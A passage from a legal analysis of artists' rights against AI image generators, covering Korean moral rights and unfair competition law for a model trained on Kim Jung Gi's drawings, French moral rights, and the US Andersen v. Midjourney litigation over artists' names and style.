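| 11 (disclosure) | The author decides whether to make a work public | Three years in prison, a fine of 30 million won, or both, if the infringement harms the author's honour |
| 12 (attribution) | The author may put a real name or pseudonym on the work, and users must normally give that name | As for Article 11 |
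| 13 (integrity) | The author may keep the work's content, form and title intact | As for Article 11 |
| 14(2) | After the author's death, people who use the work must not do what would have infringed these rights | One year in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
| 124(2) | Using a work in a way that harms the author's honour or reputation infringes moral rights | One year in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
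| 137(1) | It is an offence to make a work public under the name of someone who is not its author | One year in prison or a fine of 10 million won |

Articles 11 to 14 have the same numbers in the version of the act in force since 11 August 2026, according to a Japanese translation in 著作権情報センター's *外国著作権法令集(65)* (2026). The other article numbers and the penalties come from a December 2020 English text. They are probably still correct, since the law firm Shin & Kim's summary of the latest amendments, *저작권법, 공연법 및 국민체육진흥법 개정안의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2026), mentions no change to them.

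Kim's rights became weaker when he died. A living author can object under Article 13 to most changes without showing harm to reputation. After the author's death, Article 14(2) makes an exception for acts that do not harm the author's honour, judged by the nature and extent of the act and by prevailing social norms. If 5you had posted an altered Kim drawing a week earlier, while Kim was alive, Kim could have objected simply because it was altered. After his death, his family would have had to answer the argument that a respectful alteration did not harm his honour.

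Under Article 128, the author's close relatives or executor can ask a court to stop the act and order measures to restore the author's reputation, which might include a published correction. The Korea Copyright Commission's English text of Article 128 also mentions compensation, but for this it cites Article 123, which covers stopping infringement and destroying infringing copies. A moral rights claim may therefore not bring the family much money.

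Prosecutors can also act. Most copyright offences in Korea require a complaint from the injured party, but Article 140 exempts breaches of Article 14(2) and the offence of using a false author's name. In theory, someone could therefore be charged with mistreating a dead author's work even after the last relative entitled to sue had died.

### The copies made for training

5you copied whole drawings when he downloaded them, so the family's simplest complaint is about reproduction, an economic right under Article 16. The owner of the economic rights would have to bring that claim, and for published drawings the owner may be a publisher instead of the family.

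5you might have argued that the copying was fair use, which Korean law permits in Article 35-5. A recent case about written works suggests this defence is uncertain. The publisher Woongjin and its affiliate Woongjin Bookcen had supplied books for a text collection that the National Institute of Korean Language was building. Bizhankook reports that the copyright owners won in two courts. The appeal court held that a right to publish and distribute e-books does not include a right to turn them into AI training data, and that fair use alone does not excuse that use, even in a project with a public purpose. A court might treat a free homage by one person differently, but 5you had no licence of any kind.

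Registration would have greatly affected the damages. If the owner registered a work before the infringement, Article 125-2 lets a court award up to 10 million won for that work without proof of actual loss, or up to 50 million won if the infringement was deliberate and for profit. If 30 drawings were registered, the limit for a model that its maker gave away would be 300 million won. For unregistered drawings, the family would have to show what it had lost, which is hard when nobody sells licences to train models on an artist's work.

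Training gives the family much weaker grounds for a moral rights claim. Kim had already made the drawings public, so Article 11 does not help. The software may crop or shrink each picture, but nobody sees the result, and Article 13 in any case allows changes that are unavoidable given the nature and purpose of the use. The family would have to base any stronger claim on the model's output.

A Korean court might not apply Korean law to the downloads. If 5you made the copies on a computer in France, French law would probably govern that part of the case. Pictures that people posted or viewed in Korea would have a closer connection to Korean law.

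### Kenna's island and the limits of expression

Korean courts, like Japanese ones, require both reliance on an earlier work and similarity to its creative expression. The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) restated this test in a judgment of 3 July. Similarity would be difficult to prove against 5you, but reliance would be easy because he announced that he had trained the model on Kim's drawings.

The best-known Korean case on this point concerns photographs. In 2007 the British photographer Michael Kenna took a black-and-white picture of Solseom, a small island covered with pine trees. A few years later Korean Air used someone else's colour photograph of the island in its advertising, and Kenna's gallery sued. According to 최상필 (2014), in *사진저작물의 저작권 침해와 실질적 유사성*, the Seoul Central District Court rejected the claim on 27 March 2014. The Seoul High Court upheld the result that December. Walker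 notes in *Court Reminds Michael Kenna* that the choice of subject is an unprotected idea.

The case attracted attention well beyond photography. *모방풍경사진의 저작권 침해에 관한 연구*, a study of imitative landscape photographs, reports that some members of the public said no photographer could monopolise a piece of nature, while others pointed to the enormous time and effort that goes into a good landscape photograph. The argument from effort was weaker, because copyright does not reward effort directly. However long a photographer waits for the right conditions, copyright covers the resulting photograph and not the scene itself.

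Korean courts consider the choice of subject when they decide whether a photograph is original. *사진저작물의 저작물성과 보호범위에 관한 국내외 판례 연구*, a survey of the case law, lists it alongside how the photographer took, developed and printed the picture. All of these can help to make Kenna's photograph a protected work, but they don't prevent another photographer from choosing the same subject and photographing it differently.

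Like the island Kenna photographed, Kim's usual subjects and manner are open to anyone. Anyone may draw a packed food market in ink from a steep angle, and a model that generates a new one has not copied any particular drawing. But the comparison also partly favours Kim's family. Kenna and Korean Air's photographer both photographed something that already existed, so some resemblance was inevitable, whereas Kim invented his crowds. If a generated picture had the same arrangement of stalls, figures and gestures as one of his drawings, a shared real-life subject could not be the reason, and a court should find it easier to identify Kim's own expression.

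Two disputes from 2025 show how much an identifiable drawing helps a claimant. The American artist Mark Gonzales won a final ruling against the Korean fashion company BKAVE, which had used his bird-shaped "Angel" figure as a logo, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court*. Shin & Kim's *Korean Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Protecting Foreign Copyright on Global Platforms* (2025) describes an injunction won by a Finnish game company after someone copied or modified its characters and scenes in illustrations on social media. Gonzales and the company could each show the judge an existing design. Kim's family could do the same if the model drew a character from *Tiger the Long Tail*, his best-known comic, but not with most of the battlefields and markets.

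The pictures also had what Nieman Lab called "telltale warping", such as the bent limbs and melted objects typical of image generators in 2022. If the model had reproduced one of Kim's drawings with such errors, the family could object to the result as a damaged version of that drawing. The family has no claim under Article 13 over the same errors in a new scene, because they do not damage an existing drawing.

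### Can a homage harm an artist's honour?

Article 124(2) seems more promising at first, because it does not require a change to the work, and 5you did use Kim's drawings. The family could argue that using them to build a public model that imitates his style, three days after his death and without asking anyone, treated his life's work as raw material.

This argument is stronger than the equivalent one for Studio Ghibli because 5you chose one artist's drawings to imitate him and advertised the result with his name, while OpenAI's generator was trained on a vast number of pictures. Under Article 14(2), the court must also consider social norms, so the family could raise the timing and the reaction of other artists. 5you's good intentions would not be enough to defeat the claim, since both provisions depend on the effect on the author's honour, not on the motive.

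Even so, the family would probably lose. The people who saw the post were angry with 5you, and there is little sign that they thought less of Kim. Critics who complained that the model lacked his brilliance were praising him by comparison. Many people were outraged because they considered the model disrespectful to Kim, but disrespect does not necessarily damage a person's reputation.

At least in criminal cases, the harm need not have happened yet. The Asia Business Daily reports that in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had posted an engineer's writings on Facebook 47 times between 2015 and 2018 as if they were his own. The court held that a risk to the author's reputation was enough. A court that took the same approach to Article 124(2) might be concerned that thousands of clumsy, unlabeled pictures could circulate over the next few years, and that people who had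 never seen Kim's drawings could take them for his. But the man on Facebook had copied the engineer's texts, whereas users of 5you's model would mostly be posting pictures that Kim never drew. A court could reasonably decide that they were not using his works at all.

Korean judges can apply moral rights more easily when someone attacks an actual picture. The Asia Business Daily's *Former Admiral Who Destroyed 'Park Geun-hye Caricature' Ordered to Pay Painting Fee* reports that a court found that the people who destroyed a satirical painting of the former president had damaged property and infringed the artist's moral rights. Kim's family would likewise have a strong claim under both Article 14(2) and Article 124(2) if someone used one of his own drawings in a degrading way, and the homage defence would be hard to believe.

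### Kim's name on an AI picture

Korean law treats the three possible kinds of credit in this case differently. It does not stop 5you from asking for credit for his own work on the model. Source credit, such as "made with a model trained on Kim Jung Gi's drawings", would have been honest, but Article 12 does not require it for a new picture. A user who posted a generated market scene as a drawing by Kim would be committing false attribution, which Article 137(1) seems to cover exactly.

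The Korean offence is wider than the Japanese one, which probably doesn't cover pictures that exist only online. In Korea the offence is making a work public, which the act defines to include transmitting it over a network. Posting the picture on Twitter under Kim's name would therefore be enough.

As in Japan, though, the offence requires a "work", and an AI picture may not be one. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2025), four lawyers at the firm Yoon & Yang, report in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* the Korea Copyright Commission's opinion that AI output is not copyrightable. Their next edition, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), still lists no explicit rules or court precedents on the question. If the Commission is right, Korea has the same gap as Japan, and a person who types a one-line prompt and signs the result with Kim's name does not commit the offence.

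The Commission's opinion also means that neither 5you nor his users could easily stop other people from reusing the generated pictures. The opinion does not protect them from claims by the owners of Kim's drawings, because a picture that nobody owns can still be a copy of someone else's work.

### The unfair competition clause

The Korean counterpart to French parasitism is a general clause in the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. It prohibits using the results of another person's substantial investment or effort for one's own business without permission, if the use is contrary to fair commercial practice or orderly competition and harms that person's economic interests. The clause was item (카) of Article 2(1) in 2020, but later amendments changed the lettering. Shin & Kim's *지식재산권 분야 2020년도 주요 판결 소개* (2021) reports several 2020 court rulings on when the clause applies.

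One of those rulings concerned Golfzon, a company that reproduces real golf courses in indoor simulators. The Supreme Court held that the overall look of a course was the product of its owner's investment and that Golfzon could not use it freely. Golfzon later signed agreements with course owners, but the courses' designers then sued it for copyright infringement. The designers had to show reliance and similarity, the usual test for infringement, while the owners did not have to (Financial News, 2026). The clause is attractive to artists because it does not require that proof and can protect an overall look, which is close to what people mean by style.

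Kim spent decades building a body of work and a following, so his work would probably meet the requirement of investment or effort. The family would have more trouble with "for one's own business", because 5you gave his model away and asked only for credit. Like Ogbogu Kalu in the Mengert case, he enabled other people to profit from an artist's style without obviously profiting himself. The family would have a much stronger claim against a company that sold monthly access to a Kim Jung Gi generator, particularly if publishers began using it instead of licensing his drawings.

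A separate clause in the same act covers well-known and commercially valuable signs of a person's identity, including names, portraits and voices. It could apply to a business that advertised with Kim's name, but not to a model that imitated his style without using his name.

Korean lawyers have been cautious about applying this act to AI. In an article about AI covers that imitate singers' voices (The Korea Times, 2024), the lawyer Kim Han-kyu doubted that it would help because its purpose is to regulate counterfeit goods in commerce. His doubt is somewhat persuasive for an unpaid fan project but less so for a commercial service, since a golf simulator is not a counterfeit product either. Judges would still have to apply the clause carefully. If every recognisable style counted as the result of an artist's effort, the clause would give Michael Kenna the control over pictures of Solseom that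 copyright law denied him.

### Could the family sue in France?

5you is French, and French moral rights are perpetual, so the family might have preferred a French court. The leading case on foreign authors concerns *The Asphalt Jungle*, a black-and-white film that the American director John Huston made in 1950. Turner Entertainment later acquired the rights and had the film colourised, and the French television channel La Cinq planned to broadcast that version. Huston had compared colourisation to "pouring 40 tablespoons of sugar water over a roast", according to Caslon's *Moral Rights Cases*. After his death, his children and the screenplay's co-writer, Ben Maddow, sued to stop the broadcast.

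Huston's heirs had almost no basis for a claim under American law. Quimbee's *Huston v. Société Turner Entertainment* explains that Huston's contract gave the studio all of his copyrights in the film and excluded any claim by him to authorship or moral rights. French judges nevertheless banned the broadcast of the colourised film in urgent proceedings. The appeal court reasoned that adding colour altered a film its makers had conceived and created in black and white, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

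*Authors and Exploitations in International Private Law* dates the Cour de cassation's ruling in the dispute to 28 May 1991. The court held that the rule protecting a work's integrity applies in France wherever the work first appeared, and that the person who created the work holds the moral right regardless of what a foreign contract provides. Huston's heirs eventually received 600,000 francs. Caslon notes that Charlie Chaplin had already used his moral rights in 1959 to stop the distribution in France of a version of *The Kid* with added music.

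The ruling would help Kim's family in three ways. A French court would treat Kim as the author of his drawings even if he had signed away his rights to a Korean publisher. His heirs could object to a change without showing that it harmed his honour, so the exception in Korea's Article 14(2) would not apply. And their right would not end with a fixed list of close relatives. If 5you's model had produced a warped copy of a known drawing and someone had shown it in France, Paris would be a better place to sue than Seoul.

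None of this helps Kim's family against a new picture in his style. Huston's heirs won because the colourised film was still *The Asphalt Jungle*, scene by scene. They could not have used the ruling against a new crime film with the same shadows and camera angles. The street artist ZEUS lost his moral rights claim in Paris in January 2026 because the T-shirt he objected to did not copy his painting. A claim by Kim's family over a new picture would fail for the same reason.

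The family would also have to identify the defendant. 5you used a pseudonym, and after the death threats he had good reason to keep it, so they would need to get his real name from Twitter or the site that hosted the model. Even then, he might have no money, and other people had already downloaded the file.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The South Korean culture ministry and the Copyright Commission have run a working group on AI and copyright since 2023. The basic AI law that the National Assembly passed in December 2024 did not require companies to disclose their training data. The Korea Daily's *As AI gets artsy, copyright holders get antsy* reports that Lim Oh-kyung, a member of the Assembly, called this a "glaring flaw" and was preparing a bill to amend the Copyright Act. A disclosure rule would have made little difference in Kim's case, because 5you announced whose drawings he had used.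 It would matter more for large companies that train on many artists' work without naming them.

The entertainment industry has also faced public criticism over AI. In September 2025 the K-pop group aespa released a music video that appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and critics accused its agency, SM Entertainment, of using AI to avoid paying artists (TenAsia, *K-Pop Industry Faces Criticism Over AI Use Amid BILLLIE Plagiarism Controversy*). The moral rights in Articles 11 to 13 offer no remedy for this complaint, which is about artists losing work.

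The amendments the Assembly passed on 29 January 2026 were mainly about online piracy. According to Shin & Kim, the amendments let the ministry block infringing sites and make it an infringement to run a site for profit that links to pirated copies. They also raise the maximum penalty for infringing economic rights from five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won to seven years or 100 million won. For deliberate infringements since 11 August 2026, courts can award up to five times the proven loss.

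These changes do not mention style, and the higher damages are for economic rights only. They would not apply to what 5you did in 2022. But a developer who downloaded a dead illustrator's drawings in Korea today to train a similar model could owe the owner of the economic rights five times the loss from the copying. The illustrator's family would still have no clear claim over the new pictures the model produced.

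## Andersen v. Midjourney: artists' names and American law

Kim Jung Gi's family would have had no claim under the main American moral rights law, the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA), because its rights end when the artist dies. VARA lets living artists object when someone puts their name on a picture they did not make, which the Berne Convention does not expressly do. This right looks well suited to AI pictures, but the five artists who sued the image generator company Midjourney over its use of their names relied on trademark law instead. VARA covers too few kinds of picture to have helped them much.

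### What VARA covers

VARA gives the author of a "work of visual art" the right to claim authorship of it, and to stop others from using the author's name on any work of visual art the author did not create. If someone changes the work in a way that would harm the author's honour or reputation, the author can withdraw their name from it. Authors can also prevent intentional changes of that kind, as well as the destruction of a work of "recognized stature". The rights against alteration and destruction are most useful for physical objects. A property developer who whitewashed the graffiti at 5Pointz in New York had to pay the artists $6.75 million for 45 works.

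The definition of a work of visual art is narrow. It covers a painting, drawing, print or sculpture that exists in a single copy, or in an edition of no more than 200 copies that the artist has signed and numbered. Photographs qualify only if the photographer made them for exhibition and signed them, and the same 200-copy limit applies. Posters, books, magazines, films, electronic publications, advertising and packaging do not qualify. Works made for hire do not qualify either. These are works that employees make as part of their jobs and some works that freelancers make under written contracts.

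Because of these exclusions, VARA does not cover most of what a working illustrator produces. If Hollie Mengert painted a book cover on paper as a freelancer, VARA might protect the original painting, but not the thousands of covers printed from it. It would not protect a character she drew as a studio employee.

The right against false attribution has the same limits, because the falsely signed picture must itself be a work of visual art. An AI picture posted online under a living painter's name almost certainly does not qualify, because it is an electronic file that anyone can copy. A single print with a forged signature comes closer, but the definition also excludes anything that copyright does not protect, and American copyright requires a human author. A forger who printed a picture generated from a one-line prompt would therefore probably not violate the artist's rights, although one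 who painted the fake by hand would. The Japanese and Korean offences of using a false author's name have the same gap.

### What *Dastar* did to trademark law

When the United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989, Congress decided that existing laws protected authors' moral rights well enough. One of those laws was the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which also prohibits false statements about where goods come from. In 1976, for example, a federal appeals court let the comedy group Monty Python use it against the broadcaster ABC, which had heavily cut the group's programmes and shown them under the group's name.

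The Supreme Court made this much harder in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003). Fox had let the copyright lapse in a 1949 television series about the Second World War. Dastar copied the series, edited it and sold it on videotape as its own product, without crediting the original's makers. The Court held that the "origin" of goods under the Lanham Act means the producer of the physical goods, in this case the tapes, and not the author of the ideas or expression they contain.

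Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a duty to credit authors would turn into a search for "the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". His example was the film *Carmen Jones*, which was based on a musical, which was based on an opera, which was based on a novel. The French bill to name the authors behind an AI image had the same problem, with millions of sources. Scalia also pointed out that Congress had carefully limited the attribution right in VARA, and that those limits would be pointless if the Lanham Act gave every author a wider right.

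*Dastar* therefore blocks claims for source credit. If a company trains a generator on an illustrator's drawings and sells the results as its own work, she cannot use the Lanham Act to make it name her, which is one reason for proposals to create a new American attribution right. But the ruling does not block the opposite complaint, that the company used her name to sell pictures she had nothing to do with, since this could mislead buyers about her involvement.

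### The list of 4,700 names

In January 2023 three American artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Midjourney, Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion) and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site with its own image generator. Their complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, was largely about lost commissions. They argued that people who once had to pay an artist for a new picture "in the style" of that artist could now type the artist's name instead. Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed most of the claims that October, calling the complaint "defective in numerous respects" in his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*.

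The artists filed a new complaint, adding seven plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, Runway AI. Five of them now made a more specific claim against Midjourney. Its chief executive, David Holz, had shared a spreadsheet called "Midjourney Style List" on the chat platform Discord, naming 4,700 artists whose styles the generator could imitate. The list included Andersen, Ortiz, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye and Grzegorz Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name had become a popular prompt. The five also said that Midjourney's online showcase displayed users' pictures together with the artists' names.

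In the first complaint, the artists relied on the right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their identity. Orrick dismissed that claim, so the five replaced it with two claims under the Lanham Act, one for false endorsement and one for trade dress. Midjourney asked him to dismiss those too, but he refused on 12 August 2024 in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. At this stage a judge must assume that the claimants' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they support a plausible claim, so the order did not decide whether Midjourney had done anything wrong.

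### False endorsement

To win on false endorsement, the artists must show that they have a protectable interest in their names and that Midjourney's use of those names was likely to confuse consumers. They argued that a reasonably careful buyer of art products would probably think the artists had sponsored or approved the generator.

Midjourney replied that it had said nothing false. The artists did not deny that the generator recognised their work, and Holz had written in the same Discord discussion that the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", the latter a fantasy card game known for its illustrations. Anyone who read that would have had little reason to think the artists had agreed to anything. Orrick would not consider the extra messages so early in the case, because the two sides disagreed about what they meant. He added that even if the list was not enough to imply endorsement,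 the artists had also complained about the showcase.

Midjourney also relied on the First Amendment. Under the test it cited, someone can use a name in an expressive work unless the name has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source. This test protects, for example, a film with a celebrity's name in the title. Orrick thought it was unclear whether promoting a tool that other people use to make pictures is that kind of expression, and left the question until there was more evidence.

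An older precedent may cause the artists more trouble. In *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), an appeals court let a perfume seller advertise its product as a copy of Chanel's, because a competitor may truthfully name what it has copied. Orrick distinguished the case because nobody there had complained of confusion, but he accepted that Midjourney's use of the names might turn out to be truthful comparative advertising. For example, a claim that the generator can imitate Karla Ortiz would be truthful if the generator can do it.

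The list alone looks like weak evidence, because few readers would assume that 4,700 artists had all agreed to support the same product. The showcase is better evidence, because it put an artist's name beside a particular picture on the company's own site. But both objections are to how Midjourney promoted its generator, so the company could delete the list, take the names off the showcase and go on producing the same pictures.

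In a June 2025 discovery ruling, the court held that the content of Midjourney's training data was irrelevant to false endorsement, according to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Artists can therefore bring this claim without finding out what a company trained on. But they could not use it against a company that trained on all of an artist's pictures and never mentioned the artist's name in public.

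### Trade dress as a claim to style

Trade dress is a product's overall look, which trademark law protects when buyers take it to show who made the product. The usual examples are things like the shape of a bottle or the decor of a restaurant chain. The five artists argued that their pictures have a trade dress too, and that Midjourney let its users copy it. This is as close as American artists have come to suing over style itself. Their complaint described each look in a sentence or two:

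| Artist | Claimed trade dress |
|---|---|
| Sarah Andersen | Simple cartoons, often only in black and white, especially a comic about a dark-haired young woman with big eyes and a striped shirt |
| Gerald Brom | Dark, gritty fantasy pictures in traditional media that mix realism with gothic and counterculture elements |
| Julia Kaye | Three-panel comics in black and white, with loose lines from a thin pen, each about a small moment in Kaye's life |
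| Karla Ortiz | A blend of classical realism and impressionism, often with fantastical, macabre or surrealist themes |
| Grzegorz Rutkowski | Lavish fantasy scenes in a classical painting style |

Midjourney objected that these descriptions were too broad. Orrick agreed that some of the elements were vague when considered individually, and that nobody can own "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". But he thought he had to consider them together with the example pictures, the list, the showcase and the artists' account of CLIP, the model that links pictures with text. The artists called it a "trade dress database" that could recall each artist's look when a user typed the artist's name.

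Midjourney next objected that the looks were functional. Trademark law does not protect features that make a product work better or cost less, because competitors need them too. Courts ask whether a design has a practical advantage, whether alternatives exist, whether the seller advertises the advantage, and whether the design is cheap or simple to make. Orrick found that Midjourney had skipped this test and relied on cases about jewellery, wooden cutouts and keychains. The objection could still succeed against some of the artists, because three panels is a standard length for a comic strip and black ink is cheap to print.

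The artists must also prove that the public associates each look with a single source. Surveys, sales figures, advertising and proof of deliberate copying can all help, and Orrick thought the list of names supported an inference of deliberate copying. Finally, Midjourney argued that its users, not the company, make the pictures. Orrick considered it enough for now that the company had built CLIP into its system and promoted artists' names as prompts.

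In a footnote, Orrick acknowledged the biggest obstacle by quoting a leading trademark treatise on whether trademark law protects an artist's style: "Courts have almost uniformly said no." He also cited a photographer's suit against Warner Bros. over one of his photographs. The court held that the picture could not be a trademark, even if it was a good example of the photographer's style, because it identified him and not any goods or services he sold. Orrick thought these precedents did not readily fit a system that responds to artists' names, and he put off the question until he had a full record.

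The claim therefore depends heavily on a description of CLIP that Midjourney's experts will attack. CLIP learns statistical associations between words and pictures rather than storing a catalogue of looks, and these associations vary greatly in strength. An artist's name strongly affects some generators and has very little effect on others, so the artists would need evidence about the versions of Midjourney they are suing over.

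Trade dress could also outlast copyright, because it doesn't expire as long as buyers keep recognising it. Rutkowski's successors could in theory own lavish fantasy scenes in a classical style for centuries. In *Dastar*, the Supreme Court warned against using trademark law to get round the limits of copyright in this way. Andersen has the most convincing claim because of her recurring character with the striped shirt, but she also needs trade dress least, because she could protect that character through copyright, as an illustrator could in France.

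### Profiting from a reputation

Like the French law of parasitism, the American law of unjust enrichment is aimed at people who benefit unfairly at someone else's expense. The artists brought an unjust enrichment claim under California law. They told Orrick that it was mainly about the generators' ability to imitate their style and benefit from their reputation, and that it concerned their "artistic personas", not their works.

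Orrick answered that the artists had not written this in their complaint, which was about the use of their works to train the models. The federal Copyright Act overrides state claims that are in substance copyright claims, so he dismissed this one but let the artists try once more. By September 2026 only copyright and Lanham Act claims remained in the case. A better-drafted claim might have met the same objection, since a style exists only in an artist's works and those works are the subject matter of copyright. Free-riding claims are easier to bring in France and Korea, partly because courts there do not face this conflict between federal and state law.

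### Missing signatures

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 looked like another possible source of an attribution right. Section 1202 prohibits anyone from removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a signature, a watermark or licence terms, if they know that this will help someone infringe copyright. The artists argued that training removes this information, because generators are trained on signed and captioned pictures and then produce pictures without the signatures.

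The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim because the artists had not shown that Stable Diffusion could produce an identical copy of any of their works. If the output is a different picture, it never had a signature to remove. Judge Orrick admitted that the law was unsettled. A federal court in Texas had held that a substantially similar copy was enough, but he followed other courts on the West Coast.

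Few artists could meet his standard. DeviantArt cited a study of Stable Diffusion in which researchers tested 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training pictures and got only 109 near-copies, about three for every 10,000. The artists disputed what that result meant for their works. But a picture that shares only its style with an earlier one cannot be identical to it, so the rule never covers style imitation.

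The artists also accused Stability AI of providing false author information, because its software licence claims copyright in Stable Diffusion. Orrick thought it implausible that readers would take the licence as a claim to the artists' pictures. He dismissed both claims permanently, and the artists later formally dropped them, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), a court filing by both sides.

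Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without their names or licence terms. They gave examples that were "essentially verbatim", much closer to the originals than anything the artists had. Judge Miller (2026), writing for the court, held on 16 September that Copilot had still not removed this information, because it had created new works that never contained it rather than taking it off existing copies.

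Reactions to the case show its importance for attribution. Six months before the ruling, Bersh (2026) wrote in *Beyond Infringement* that section 1202 requires this information to be copied along with the work. On that reading, the section comes close to a general right of attribution for copies. EFF (2025), the digital rights group that also opposed protecting style, had argued that Congress never created such a right, and noted that the programmers had not claimed the new code infringed their copyright. EFF's Mullin (2026) welcomed the result as a win for programmers and internet users in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*.

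The programmers also argued that the companies removed the information while preparing the training data, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide this because the programmers had failed to raise it properly. This theory would suit some visual artists better, since a developer who crops signatures off drawings has plainly altered existing copies. It has had little success so far. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from art used in training, but allowed the artist to amend it. Even a win would only punish the removal of names from training pictures, without putting artists' names on the images the generator makes.

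### Where the case stands

No court has decided whether Midjourney confused anyone or copied anyone's trade dress. Eight of the ten artists remain in the case; McKernan and one other are no longer in it. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that Orrick has extended the schedule twice in 2026. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. There is no trial date, but on 29 September 2027 Orrick will hear arguments about whether the case can go ahead as a class action and whether he can decide any claims without a trial.

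Whether the case can proceed as a class action is very important for artists on the list who are not famous enough to sue alone. The plaintiffs proposed a class of everyone on the list whose name users had typed into Midjourney prompts. The companies say the artists' situations differ too much. The plaintiffs have a reasonable answer on false endorsement, because the same list and website could have misled the public about all the artists. Trade dress claims are much harder to handle as a group. For each of up to 4,700 artists, a court would have to define the artist's look, decide whether it was functional, and ask whether the public recognised it.

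The artists' copyright claims against all four companies also continue. They concern the copying of particular works for training and the possibility that the models contain copies of them. If the artists win on these claims, they could receive damages, but the court would be enforcing their economic rights, not a right to their style.

### The Hachette covers

In New York, the freelance artist Robert Santora lost a dispute with the publisher Hachette over allegedly AI-made imitations of his book covers. Weld (2025), in *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*, reported that Santora had sued over covers for the romance and thriller writer Sandra Brown, whose earlier covers he had designed. According to Perspectives' *Romancing the AI*, a law firm's note on the case, he said that Hachette had used AI to make new covers with the "look and feel" he had developed. His design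 put Brown's name in large sans-serif letters and gave the covers a cleaner, more unified appearance.

The firm thought Santora faced difficulties, because nobody can own a large font or a modern look. But copyright can protect a particular combination of ordinary elements, such as a specific layout with specific colours and lettering, if the combination reflects creative choices. Santora had to show that Hachette had copied such a combination and not just the conventions of romance covers.

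The judge dismissed his claims in July 2026. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* attributes the dismissal to a lack of substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. The words "For Now" in the headline suggest that the dispute may continue.

Santora's case was stronger than most in some respects. He could name his own earlier works, the new covers served the same author's books, and the defendant was a large publisher rather than an anonymous user. None of this made up for the lack of similar expression, and Hachette's alleged use of AI made no difference. VARA could not have helped him either, because it excludes books and their covers.

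Stability AI is now using a similar defence against EVOX Productions, a company that licenses photographs of cars. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports Stability's argument that EVOX wants to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, lighting and camera height. Stability also cites the *GitHub* ruling to argue that making a new picture without EVOX's watermark does not remove one. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027.

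### Do courts protect style without admitting it?

Benjamin Sobel thinks the usual claim that copyright does not protect style is misleading, because courts protect more of it than they admit. The best-known case in his favour is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). In 1976 *The New Yorker* published a cover by Saul Steinberg that showed a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, with the rest of the world shrunk to a strip beyond the Hudson River. Eight years later Columbia Pictures advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that showed the view across Manhattan in the other direction, towards Moscow.

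The judge ruled for Steinberg without a trial, though he accepted that anyone could use the idea of a map drawn from a self-centred New Yorker's point of view. Both pictures showed a view down a wide street and across two avenues to the water, with a band of blue wash for the sky and a red strip along the horizon. The poster also used details from some of Steinberg's buildings and his spiky block lettering. The judge considered the similarity in style significant because style is "one ingredient of 'expression'". There was no doubt about the source because Columbia's art director had told the poster's illustrator to use Steinberg's picture.

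The ruling gives Sobel good support on one point, because the judge treated style as part of the evidence and did not set it aside before comparing the pictures. American courts often ask whether an ordinary person would find the "total concept and feel" of two works similar, and that seems hard to answer without responding to style. In a 1970 case about greeting cards, the Ninth Circuit found infringement even though the cards' text was not protected, because the combination of words, drawings, lettering and mood was so similar. By contrast, the EU Court of Justice held in *Mio/Konektra* that a similar overall impression is not enough for infringement.

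But Steinberg could compare the poster with a specific picture of his. If Columbia had asked its illustrator to draw Chicago in Steinberg's spiky line, without copying his buildings or layout, he would probably have lost. *Steinberg* helps an artist when a user uploads one of their pictures as a reference and the output keeps its composition and details as well as its style. It helps much less when users enter an artist's name and generate scenes that don't resemble any particular picture by that artist.

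Sobel partly answers this by pointing out that courts regularly protect interests that span several works, as American law does for characters. In 2015, for example, the Ninth Circuit protected the Batmobile because it had kept certain distinctive features through many design changes over the decades. If a court can recognise one car across many comics and films, it could perhaps recognise one artist's expression across many paintings. The comparison works well for Andersen's woman in the striped shirt. It is weaker for Brom or Ortiz, because gothic realism is a way of painting that many artists need, whereas they can easily leave a particular invented car out of their pictures.

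Sobel is right that "style is not protected" is a poor guide to how courts rule when two pictures look very similar. The rule is still reliable when the pictures share only a style, and Santora's loss suggests that judges will continue to dismiss such claims early in a case.

### A test of the Copyright Office's position

In its July 2024 report, the U.S. Copyright Office declined to recommend protecting style, partly to keep styles free for later artists and partly because it thought existing laws might deal with unfair or deceptive imitation. Orrick's order came less than two weeks later, and *Andersen* has since become the main test of whether those laws are enough. The Office was right that the Lanham Act can reach a company that advertises with artists' names, at least far enough for a claim to survive a motion to dismiss. It is much less clear that the Act covers a company that makes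 the same pictures without naming anyone. If the trade dress claim succeeds in 2027, artists will have something close to the right in style that the Office declined to recommend. If it fails, they will have a good argument that existing remedies are inadequate.

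## OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists

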